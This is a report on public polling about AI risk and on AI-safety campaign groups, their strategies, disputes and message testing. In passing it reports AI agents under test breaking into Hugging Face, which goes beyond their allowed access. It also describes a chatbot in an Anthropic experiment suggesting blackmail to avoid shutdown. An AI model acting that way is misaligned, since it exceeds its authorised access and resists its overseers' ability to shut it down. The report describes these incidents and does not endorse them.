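Concern about extinction is common, but weaker than the highest poll figures suggest. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned and the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. People can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, as most are about a house fire. When The Argument asked a few months earlier whether extinction was likely, only 27 per cent said it was. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 48 per cent were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", but this wording mixes worry with probability, so the result is hard to compare with the other two polls.

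Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A third is still a large share for an idea that most people knew only from films a few years earlier.

Navigator asked Americans to pick their top two concerns from a list. Safety and security came first with 44 per cent, ahead of the economy and society, each with 35 per cent. But the safety and security category included cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity", so people who feared phone scams and people who feared extinction would have chosen the same category. When Navigator asked about specific dangers, 75 per cent were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, and 72 per cent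 about fake content.

In June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. AP-NORC found that about 80 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The result on human control is encouraging for the AI safety field, but some respondents may have been thinking of self-driving lorries rather than superintelligence. Campaigners can therefore find a majority for action on AI much more easily than a majority whose main fear is existential risk.

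### The parties change places

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these percentages for "more concerned", counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
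| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Overall concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly changed since, but Democrats and Republicans have moved in opposite directions. The gap between the parties in 2026 is half as large as it was in 2021. For anyone who hopes to keep the issue out of party politics, the direction of these shifts is more worrying than the size of the gap. Moderates in both parties have barely changed since 2023. Most of the movement came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, who tend to follow politics closely and so may be taking cues from their leaders.

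The parties remain closer on policy. Navigator found that majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), independents (56 per cent) and Republicans (61 per cent) supported more regulation. AP-NORC found a wider gap on speed, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll in September. In October, Navigator gave Democrats a nine-point lead. Navigator's pollsters and advisers come largely from Democratic and progressive groups, which may have affected the result, but so may news in the month between the polls. In Navigator's survey, 44 per cent trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent on immigration, so a party could still make AI its own issue.

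### Surveys outside the United States

Most polls on AI risk cover Americans, partly because most of the leading companies are American. A German government survey in June 2023 is an early exception. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over and asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers and found that support depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

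A larger survey, begun in 2024, questioned 24,493 people in 11 rich countries. Social Europe (2026) reports that majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 per cent in Britain. The survey also varied what respondents were told about AI's effect on jobs. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when job losses brought companies no extra profit, and lowest when AI created new jobs alongside the losses. Much of the demand for regulation therefore seems to depend on who gains and who loses, so a government that could point to new jobs might weaken that demand without making AI any safer.

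Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested what people would choose when desirable goals conflict. In December 2025 they ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical regulations on AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The regulations varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms made them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. With this method, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can infer how much each feature matters to respondents without asking them directly.

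People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This figure slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs. In the other pairs, people chose the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time.

This is still much closer than ordinary polls suggest. In May 2026, 80 per cent of 1,002 registered voters said they would put protecting the public first and 19 per cent said innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The difference in samples probably doesn't explain the gap, since the United States was among the countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found the strongest preference for safety. It is more likely that the direct question makes the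 issue obvious and one answer sound more responsible. In the experiment, safety was one of several features, as it is in a real bill.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but in the two countries that a pause would need most, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Fox News also found American voters split, with 51 per cent for coordinating AI rules with other countries and 49 per cent for acting alone. The Maryland surveys, however, found large majorities in both parties for a treaty on large-scale AI, so Americans may like a specific agreement better than international regulation in general.

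Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, is out of line with what citizens want. Their evidence supports this claim about preferences. Their suggestion that such policies may meet more public resistance is less certain, because the experiment did not measure how much respondents cared. They rated even the less popular proposals above the middle of the scale. The researchers take this as broad support for regulation, but it may partly reflect the same tendency to agree that affected the AIMS survey.

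### Support is not yet a priority

The cleanest test of salience is to ask people to name issues without giving them a list. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked Americans to describe, in their own words, up to five problems for the government to work on. Some 71 per cent mentioned an economic issue and 44 per cent mentioned immigration (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025). AI was also missing from the Gallup list of the country's most important problems that McGuire cited when he predicted a backlash.

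People are more likely to choose AI as an important issue when a poll lists it, because the list reminds them of it. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues, but AI was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The firm shows people a few issues at a time, asks which is most important, and builds a ranking from many such choices.

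Navigator Research has the clearest record of that rise. It asks people to select the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7 per cent included AI in December 2025, 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October. No other issue grew as much during the year, and AI drew level with crime and taxes. More people chose inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (41 per cent).

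A respondent gives up very little by naming AI as a fifth choice, so 21 per cent is a generous measure of how many people care. Fewer people choose AI when a poll makes it harder to choose, and AP-NORC made it even easier by letting respondents call as many issues as they liked a high priority for the next Congress. The poll reached 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October, according to Fakti.bg's *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*. KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent called new laws regulating AI a high priority, and about 80 per cent said the same of lowering the cost of living.

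| What respondents did | Poll | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rated each priority separately | AP-NORC, October 2026 | About 40% called new AI laws a high priority |
| Chose five issues | Navigator, October 2026 | 21% |
| Chose two issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| Rated how much they cared about 13 issues | Bores's organisation, September 2026 | Last |
| Compared issues a few at a time | Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | 30th of 40 |

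Some of these differences come from timing, since AI was rising as an issue all year. But the poll for Bores's organisation was in September, the same month Navigator recorded 16 per cent. About half of its 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, yet AI still ranked last on the list.

Salience and opinion can also move separately. In Pew's surveys the share of worried Americans stayed almost level from 2023 to June 2026, while Navigator and Blue Rose Research both found that AI had gained importance. In Navigator's polls, AI became a higher priority between September and October while people's view of it improved. Some of the people who newly want Congress to focus on AI may like the technology, or want the United States to build it faster. An advocate who counts the whole 21 per cent as supporters of safety rules may be including people who would vote against them.

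Politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, and in spring 2026 few senior congressional staff thought AI would be a top issue for voters. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterm elections. Ninety-three per cent named inflation, and 6 per cent named AI or data centres. Democratic and Republican staff gave almost the same answers.

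## Campaign groups and the dispute over a mass movement, 2023 to 2026

Polls show that many people worry about AI, but politicians seldom feel pressure from them unless somebody organises them. Since 2023 several small groups have tried to do so. They disagree about whether to break the law, which allies to accept and how harshly to speak of people who work at AI companies. Some specialists who also fear that AI could cause human extinction think nobody should build a mass movement.

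### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023, at first as a server on the chat service Discord. The group wants a pause, and eventually a binding treaty to enforce it. It protested outside the Bletchley Park summit that November, and in May 2024 it coordinated protests in 13 countries, according to PauseAI's list of milestones.

PauseAI had just over 600 members when the Future of Life Institute gave it a grant in 2025. By the middle of 2026 it had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. By its own account, it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year.

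PauseAI is a federation. It says its national groups typically have their own website and legal entity, and they plan their own campaigns. Each adopts the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and uses the name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. PauseAI hopes this will let it grow quickly without its message changing. Until December 2025 a loose group of about twenty people ran the organisation. A small paid team then took over under Maxime Fournes, a deep learning engineer who had spent two years as an unpaid volunteer, mostly building up the French group.

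Much of the national groups' work is lobbying. The German group has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for limits on AI. The French group has over a hundred paying members and its own staff, and it asked candidates in municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety.

The campaign groups' results are harder to judge than their activity. In 2025, 60 British policymakers signed PauseAI UK's open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The magazine article that first reported the letter also revealed that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone is not proof, and early access is much less than the pause PauseAI wants.

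PauseAI calls its London march of February 2026 the largest AI safety protest up to that point. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated peak attendance at 300. Pull the Plug, a newer group that joined the march, counted 500 over the day, including a public assembly afterwards. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

The British group thought this growth might continue. *One year of PauseAI UK* claimed that PauseAI's protests doubled in size every seven months, and imagined a march of a million people that would force the prime minister to open negotiations for a pause. If 300 people marched in February 2026, the size of a march m months later would be

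300 × 2^(m/7)

At that rate, reaching a million marchers would take almost seven years. One commenter compared the claim with a forecast by the group behind *AI 2027* that AI would outperform top human experts by February 2029. The formula gives about 10,600 marchers by that date.

It also gives about 730 for November 2026. On the 21st of that month, hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's offices to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). "Hundreds" is too vague to show whether the trend had held or turnout had hardly grown since February. The earlier march had also drawn on several other groups, so comparing the two does not reliably measure PauseAI's own growth.

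### The October funding gap

In June 2026 PauseAI announced that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and about $1 million to complete that team and expand into Asia. With $3.5 million it would also pay for its first advertising. PauseAI UK was also short of money at one point, and appealed for donations when it had about three months of funds left.

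Volunteers then began signing up much faster. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report from that autumn, says volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, nearly 14 times the rate before the break-in.

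The November march shows that PauseAI's British group was still active after the deadline. It is weaker evidence that the global organisation closed its funding gap, because volunteers can march even if nobody pays an executive team. A surge of volunteers also costs money at first because somebody has to train them, and PauseAI had said in June that people were already joining faster than it could take them in.

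### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Elmore leads, lobbies Congress and organises demonstrations. It too has struggled to raise money. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder, had given the group nothing in its main round of grants. She has also said that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons".

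Later in 2026 PauseAI told its supporters by email that it no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. It said that its members criticise harmful actions but do not attack people's character, and that such attacks were contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore had written that it was wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in them. She had also compared a future reckoning for those responsible to the Nuremberg trials. She believes that polite criticism is too easy to ignore and that confrontation brings in donations and recruits.

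Many people in the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* supported the break but thought PauseAI had explained it badly, because they did not see how criticizing someone's character could count as violence. A movement that accuses companies of gambling with everyone's lives will also find it hard to avoid implying something about the people who run them. Others thought the rule made practical sense because AI researchers are more likely to change sides if they can do so with dignity, while those who expect to be put on trial have reason to keep fighting.

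The shared name had made the problem worse. One participant had hesitated to join PauseAI UK after assuming that Elmore spoke for all of PauseAI. Yudkowsky wrote that if he were in the global group's position, he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change its name.

### Four roles in a movement

PauseAI uses a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American social movement strategist, to describe its place among other groups. Moyer thought a lasting movement needs people in four roles and tends to stall when one role is missing or crowds out the others.

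The Citizen treats concern about the issue as normal and respectable. PauseAI puts scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton in this role, along with the people who explain their work to the public. The Reformer works through institutions, drafting laws and briefing officials. The Rebel forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance. The Change Agent educates ordinary people and organises them into a lasting force, and PauseAI claims this role for itself. It says it holds protests to show how many people care, not to defy the authorities.

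PauseAI admits that the scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb. It is useful for explaining why a group that writes no laws might still help one that does. But the roles are clearer to organisers than to everyone else. A passer-by who sees people with placards outside an AI company cannot easily tell whether they are Change Agents or Rebels.

PauseAI relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly for its view of what impresses politicians. He argued that movements win attention by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Worthiness means that supporters look serious, unity that they ask for the same thing, and commitment that they will give something up for the cause.

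These qualities can conflict. PauseAI built a tool that lets supporters send their representative a personalised email in under a minute, and used it in a campaign that produced thousands of emails across 14 countries. The tool increases numbers, but an email that takes a minute shows little commitment. PauseAI therefore leaves meetings with politicians to experienced volunteers, who can show the worthiness that quick emails lack.

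### ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and paid creators

ControlAI, a British non-profit, fits Moyer's Reformer role better. Its staff brief legislators on the risk of extinction, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Together, the videos on its own YouTube channel drew little more than 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI also pays for publicity, and one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, while an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

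The Future of Life Institute has tried to recruit the widest possible range of allies. In October 2025 it announced a Statement on Superintelligence signed by AI researchers, religious leaders, business figures, national security staff and actors. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Unlike the institute's earlier letters, it would let the public keep the ban in place indefinitely by withholding support.

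A later declaration of policy priorities, with headings including "Keeping Humans In Charge", won support from both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Such broad agreement is useful when opponents try to present AI safety as partisan, but people can sign a general principle for very different reasons.

The institute also funds online creators. It has supported 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month, which over six months would equal PauseAI's three-year budget. A separate programme, the Frame Fellowship, trained about a dozen creators for eight weeks in 2026. During that time they had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation or catastrophe.

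Creators can reach people who would never read a policy paper, but they compete for attention. At a Frame event in Berkeley, the YouTuber Drew Spartz described a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. The new word referred to a detail deep in the research paper, but the change also illustrates Vaughan's fear that publicity favours the crudest version of an idea.

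Sponsored creators do not necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who did the sponsored SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill us. His candour may make him more trustworthy to viewers who suspect propaganda, but his doubt also suggests that many of those 1.8 million viewers did not become supporters. PauseAI cites research by the sociologist Damon Centola, who found that people usually need encouragement from several people they trust before they do something demanding or controversial. If that applies here, videos can spread awareness, but local groups will still have to recruit activists.

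### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

Most AI campaign groups avoid breaking the law, and PauseAI forbids its members to do so. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Stop AI, a group based in the San Francisco area, borrows from Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group known for civil disobedience. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre.

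Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute, during which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025 and has always been nonviolent. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of the group.

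Pull the Plug began in London in January 2026 and had about 300 members by the autumn. It wants to give ordinary people "a real say" in how AI is used, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). Its members have interrupted industry events, including a dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak. A video of one member's speech from a chair at an AI conference got 153,000 likes on Instagram. In August, Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, and she is thought to be the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

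Other protesters have looked for legal tactics that are hard to ignore. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily wait out a one-day protest. In March 2026 he organised Stop the AI Race, a rally outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

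The rally asked the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if all the others did. This demand addresses the objection that a company that pauses alone will fall behind. A chief executive gives up little by agreeing, so the promise may change nothing until every rival has agreed. The demand is also hard to chant, and Transformer doubted that such hedged demands could draw a large crowd.

A wider coalition held a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including Stop the AI Race, National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), the protesters wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

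### Leicht's case against a movement

In September 2025, before most of these events, Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that such efforts would probably do more harm than good. He later warned that public attention would fix on the wrong issues.

His first objection is that useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a halt at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power for training, would already have been asking for something unworkable. Specialists can quickly drop an outdated proposal, but volunteers who have spent years demanding it may feel betrayed. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with many motives behind one demand, and he thinks it could not easily have moved them to another cause.

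A movement also needs a way to tell whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which helps them move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction in this way. Leicht points out that an apparent victory may even be harmful, for example if companies stop releasing advanced models and use them only in-house.

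Because the movement has no clear measure of success, he expects stronger political forces to redirect it. A technical argument about loss of control will persuade few people to join, so organisers will have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality or the environment. The people this attracts may then set the agenda.

Leicht also fears that organising would spoil existing public support. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. He thinks this happened partly because the opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign that many other voters agree with them. If safety donors recruited those activists, opponents can call the campaign astroturf (a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one) and dismiss real concern along with it.

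Finally, he worries about guilt by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so a noisy protest may shape their view of the whole field, including researchers who had nothing to do with the protest. Opponents can easily link the protesters to the researchers if they share donors.

Leicht prefers small organisations that speak for particular people on particular issues. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Similar groups could represent artists or workers. They can pressure politicians without claiming to represent AI safety, so their mistakes would do the field less damage.

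### What the campaigners answer

In response to the first objection, PauseAI says that its demand is a tool and that it would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared. It also says that politicians who hear from worried voters will find any serious safety law easier to pass. The demand has lasted well, partly because it names no particular model or amount of computing power. But Leicht doubts whether the members would follow if the leaders changed course, and the leaders have not yet had to do so.

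To guard against capture, PauseAI relies on its charter and revocable licences, and says it keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling. In practice that distance is hard to keep. PauseAI organised the February march with groups that care mostly about present-day harms, and in 2026 it ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start conversations about extinction. PauseAI says that people who came to the London assembly over present harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own. But they had just spent the day on a march that PauseAI helped to run, so this is not strong evidence about anyone else.

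Some campaigners think the field should worry less about capture. Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI whatever happens. The constituencies that turn up will shape the law, and he expects it to leave out AI safety concerns if safety advocates stay away. People who are already losing work to AI, or suffering from fake sexual images of themselves, also have the most reason to keep fighting. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, calls such issues "side roads" to the real destination. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, has found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so the issue has little prominence to lose.

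The argument works only if campaigns on other AI issues lead people to take up extinction risk. A law on deepfakes or data centres could satisfy the people who demanded it without restricting the training of superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, told Transformer that the climate movement copes with its many disagreements because everyone wants to limit warming. Writers who strike over AI and families who oppose a data centre have no such common goal. She thought the groups might find one if they met regularly.

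The walkout in October is some evidence against Leicht's prediction of capture, since nurses and climate activists took up a demand much like the one AI safety campaigners had been making. But most of the 18 partners are progressive organisations, so conservatives could come to see the demand as a progressive cause even if the coalition doesn't change it.

His prediction about astroturf has come closer to the truth. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) put "protests" in quotation marks when describing demonstrations that September. The accusers have some evidence, since sponsors do pay for some of the videos and Pull the Plug's backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. Yet nobody paid for the jump in PauseAI's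 sign-ups after Coxon's resignation, and money cannot explain why most Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023.

The Senate vote that Leicht used as his example shows how hard it is to assign credit. PauseAI counts it among its successes because its volunteers had contacted their senators. Leicht thinks their contribution was tiny compared with Bannon's, and that it did no harm because it was so small.

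By 2026 he sounded less sure that experts should keep the argument to themselves. He told Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else. He remained wary of simplifying existential risk for people without the background to judge it, and although he admitted that he had no solution, he still opposed a popular movement.

### What earlier movements suggest

European protests against genetically modified crops are an encouraging precedent for campaigners. *Go Mobilize*, an essay comparing them with protests for an AI pause, notes that the European protests were small but received a lot of press coverage. They succeeded against an industry that probably spent more on lobbying than AI companies did when the essay appeared. Sudden events were crucial because they quickly changed public opinion and pushed governments towards regulation. The essay describes a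 lack of political allies as the main obstacle to AI protests, but that obstacle had shrunk by September 2026, when a senator and a congressman had a bill for a pause.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Supermarkets had good reason to drop modified crops because shoppers gained little from them and could buy something else, but many people like their chatbots. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years around 2000, while farmers in North and South America kept planting them. That result could satisfy Europeans who did not want to eat such food, but a halt on one continent is not enough if the danger is a superintelligence that could kill everyone.

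The 1980s campaign for a nuclear freeze had aims closer to PauseAI's. It made the easily understood demand that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for a freeze in 1983, but President Reagan opposed it and won re-election by a landslide the following year.

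The superpowers never agreed to the freeze. In 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy a class of nuclear missiles, but historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve and how much a new Soviet leader does. The campaign drew far larger crowds than any AI group has, and large majorities agreed with it in polls, though most of those people evidently did not vote on the issue. If the campaign's pressure worked at all, it helped produce a different agreement from the one it had asked for, and only several years later.

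Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. Abolitionists combined parliamentary lobbying with popular support and defeated a trade that was deeply embedded in the economy. But PauseAI thinks it has two or three years to build a movement, while the abolitionists took two decades after founding their committee in 1787 to get the slave trade banned, and about three more to get slavery itself abolished.

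### Radical flanks and violence

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's extreme groups do to its moderate ones. Elmore argued in 2023 that it would help, because loud demands make negotiators look reasonable. Rogers gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group declared that it had failed. Social Change Lab still credits it with making insulation a national issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Energy prices were also soaring around then, so politicians had other reasons to discuss insulation.

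Leicht accepts that much research finds such benefits, but only where the public can clearly tell moderates from radicals. That is hard when two groups share the name PauseAI, or when a group that rejects direct action marches beside one that practises it. The break with PauseAI US was partly an attempt to make the difference clear. Fournes has also called direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray their critics as criminals.

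Rogers thinks violence can bring down a whole movement. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives. These remain allegations. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

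Thirty-four messages in two years is fewer than two a month, on a server that anyone could join, so the connection is weak evidence of what PauseAI taught or tolerated. It still brought the group unwelcome attention. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory language from "doomers". A blog in the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. This complicates Leicht's argument, because opponents could have linked the attack to AI safety through the book even if no protest group had existed.

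Some language from within the field has been reckless. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words.

Transformer argues that peaceful organising makes violence less likely because it gives frightened people something else to do. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change have led to few attacks on oil executives. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects anti-AI violence to become more prominent, and thinks it could draw in more people if governments ignore demands for accountability. In September, vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres.

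Both arguments assume that a peaceful group or a responsive government can reach the people most likely to turn violent. Some of those people may not belong to any group. PauseAI can expel a member who advocates violence, but it has no such power over a non-member who reads the same books and acts alone.

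## Which messages move people to act

Campaigners who want recruits have to decide whether to open by saying that AI may kill everyone, or to start with jobs, children or electricity bills and bring up extinction later. Researchers have tested these choices, but most of their experiments measured what people felt or intended minutes after reading a message, and few measured what people did.

### Extinction scores 14 out of 100

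Messages about extinction were the least effective at making people willing to act in a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay on campaign strategy, describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

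The strongest harm scored exactly 100, so the index probably shows how each harm did relative to the others. The score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act, or that environmental messages recruit seven times as many people. An index can also make small differences look large. If 30 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of another would act, a researcher can still place the two groups at opposite ends of a scale.

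More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure combines participants who read about different harms, so it does not show that readers of the extinction message signed less often. The Lab had planned eight groups per country, according to *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. If the British trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With about a quarter of them signing, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

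The proposal also warned that messages which work in a controlled study might fail outside it. As a real-world check, the essay compares the 300 people at the London march of February 2026 with the more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes far more effort than signing, and the march did not test the extinction message alone. *One year of PauseAI UK* says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, turned out in equal numbers.

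### Why extinction might put people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation for weak results like this. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety.

Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that people avoid thinking about their own death, and that a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches their attention and then makes them defensive. According to terror management theory, a body of research in social psychology, people who are reminded of death cling to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and play down or reject the reminder.

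They also blame people's tendency to underestimate anything that doubles repeatedly. A reader who doesn't grasp such growth will find a scenario like *AI 2027* unrealistic, because its later events depend on AI improving faster and faster. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They don't list distance in time as a barrier, although they call extinction a "long-term" threat when interpreting their results.

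One proposal is to talk about harms that people can picture. To find out which ones, its proponents surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

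Forced ranking stops people from rating everything highly, but one theme always comes last, even if all six would move people to act or none would. The study also had no comparison group that saw no messages. The researchers wanted to learn what would "truly drive action", but they measured which messages people preferred and didn't give them any action to take.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored in the middle of the scale. Better-written messages might also have raised the score for existential risk.

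The survey did not test the psychological explanations, and some of its results fit the theory about death poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both are about mass death. The theme of children also brought death to mind. In focus groups, people who responded to it kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had been linked to chatbots.

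Personal connection explains these results better, since any parent can imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues use it to explain an apparent exception, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they consider successful public persuasion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many people then alive remembered bombed cities. If this explanation is right, extinction messages may work better once people have lived through frightening AI incidents. A gradual takeoff would bring more of these incidents, and a test from October 2025 would then be a poor guide to later years.

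The American survey and the British trial had similar results for messages about extinction, but not for the alternatives. Messages about jobs did best in the American survey but only moderately well in the British trial. The American survey did not include environmental harms. The American focus groups suggest caution about jobs, because participants cared a great deal about losing theirs but seldom connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

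### Does extinction crowd out other harms?

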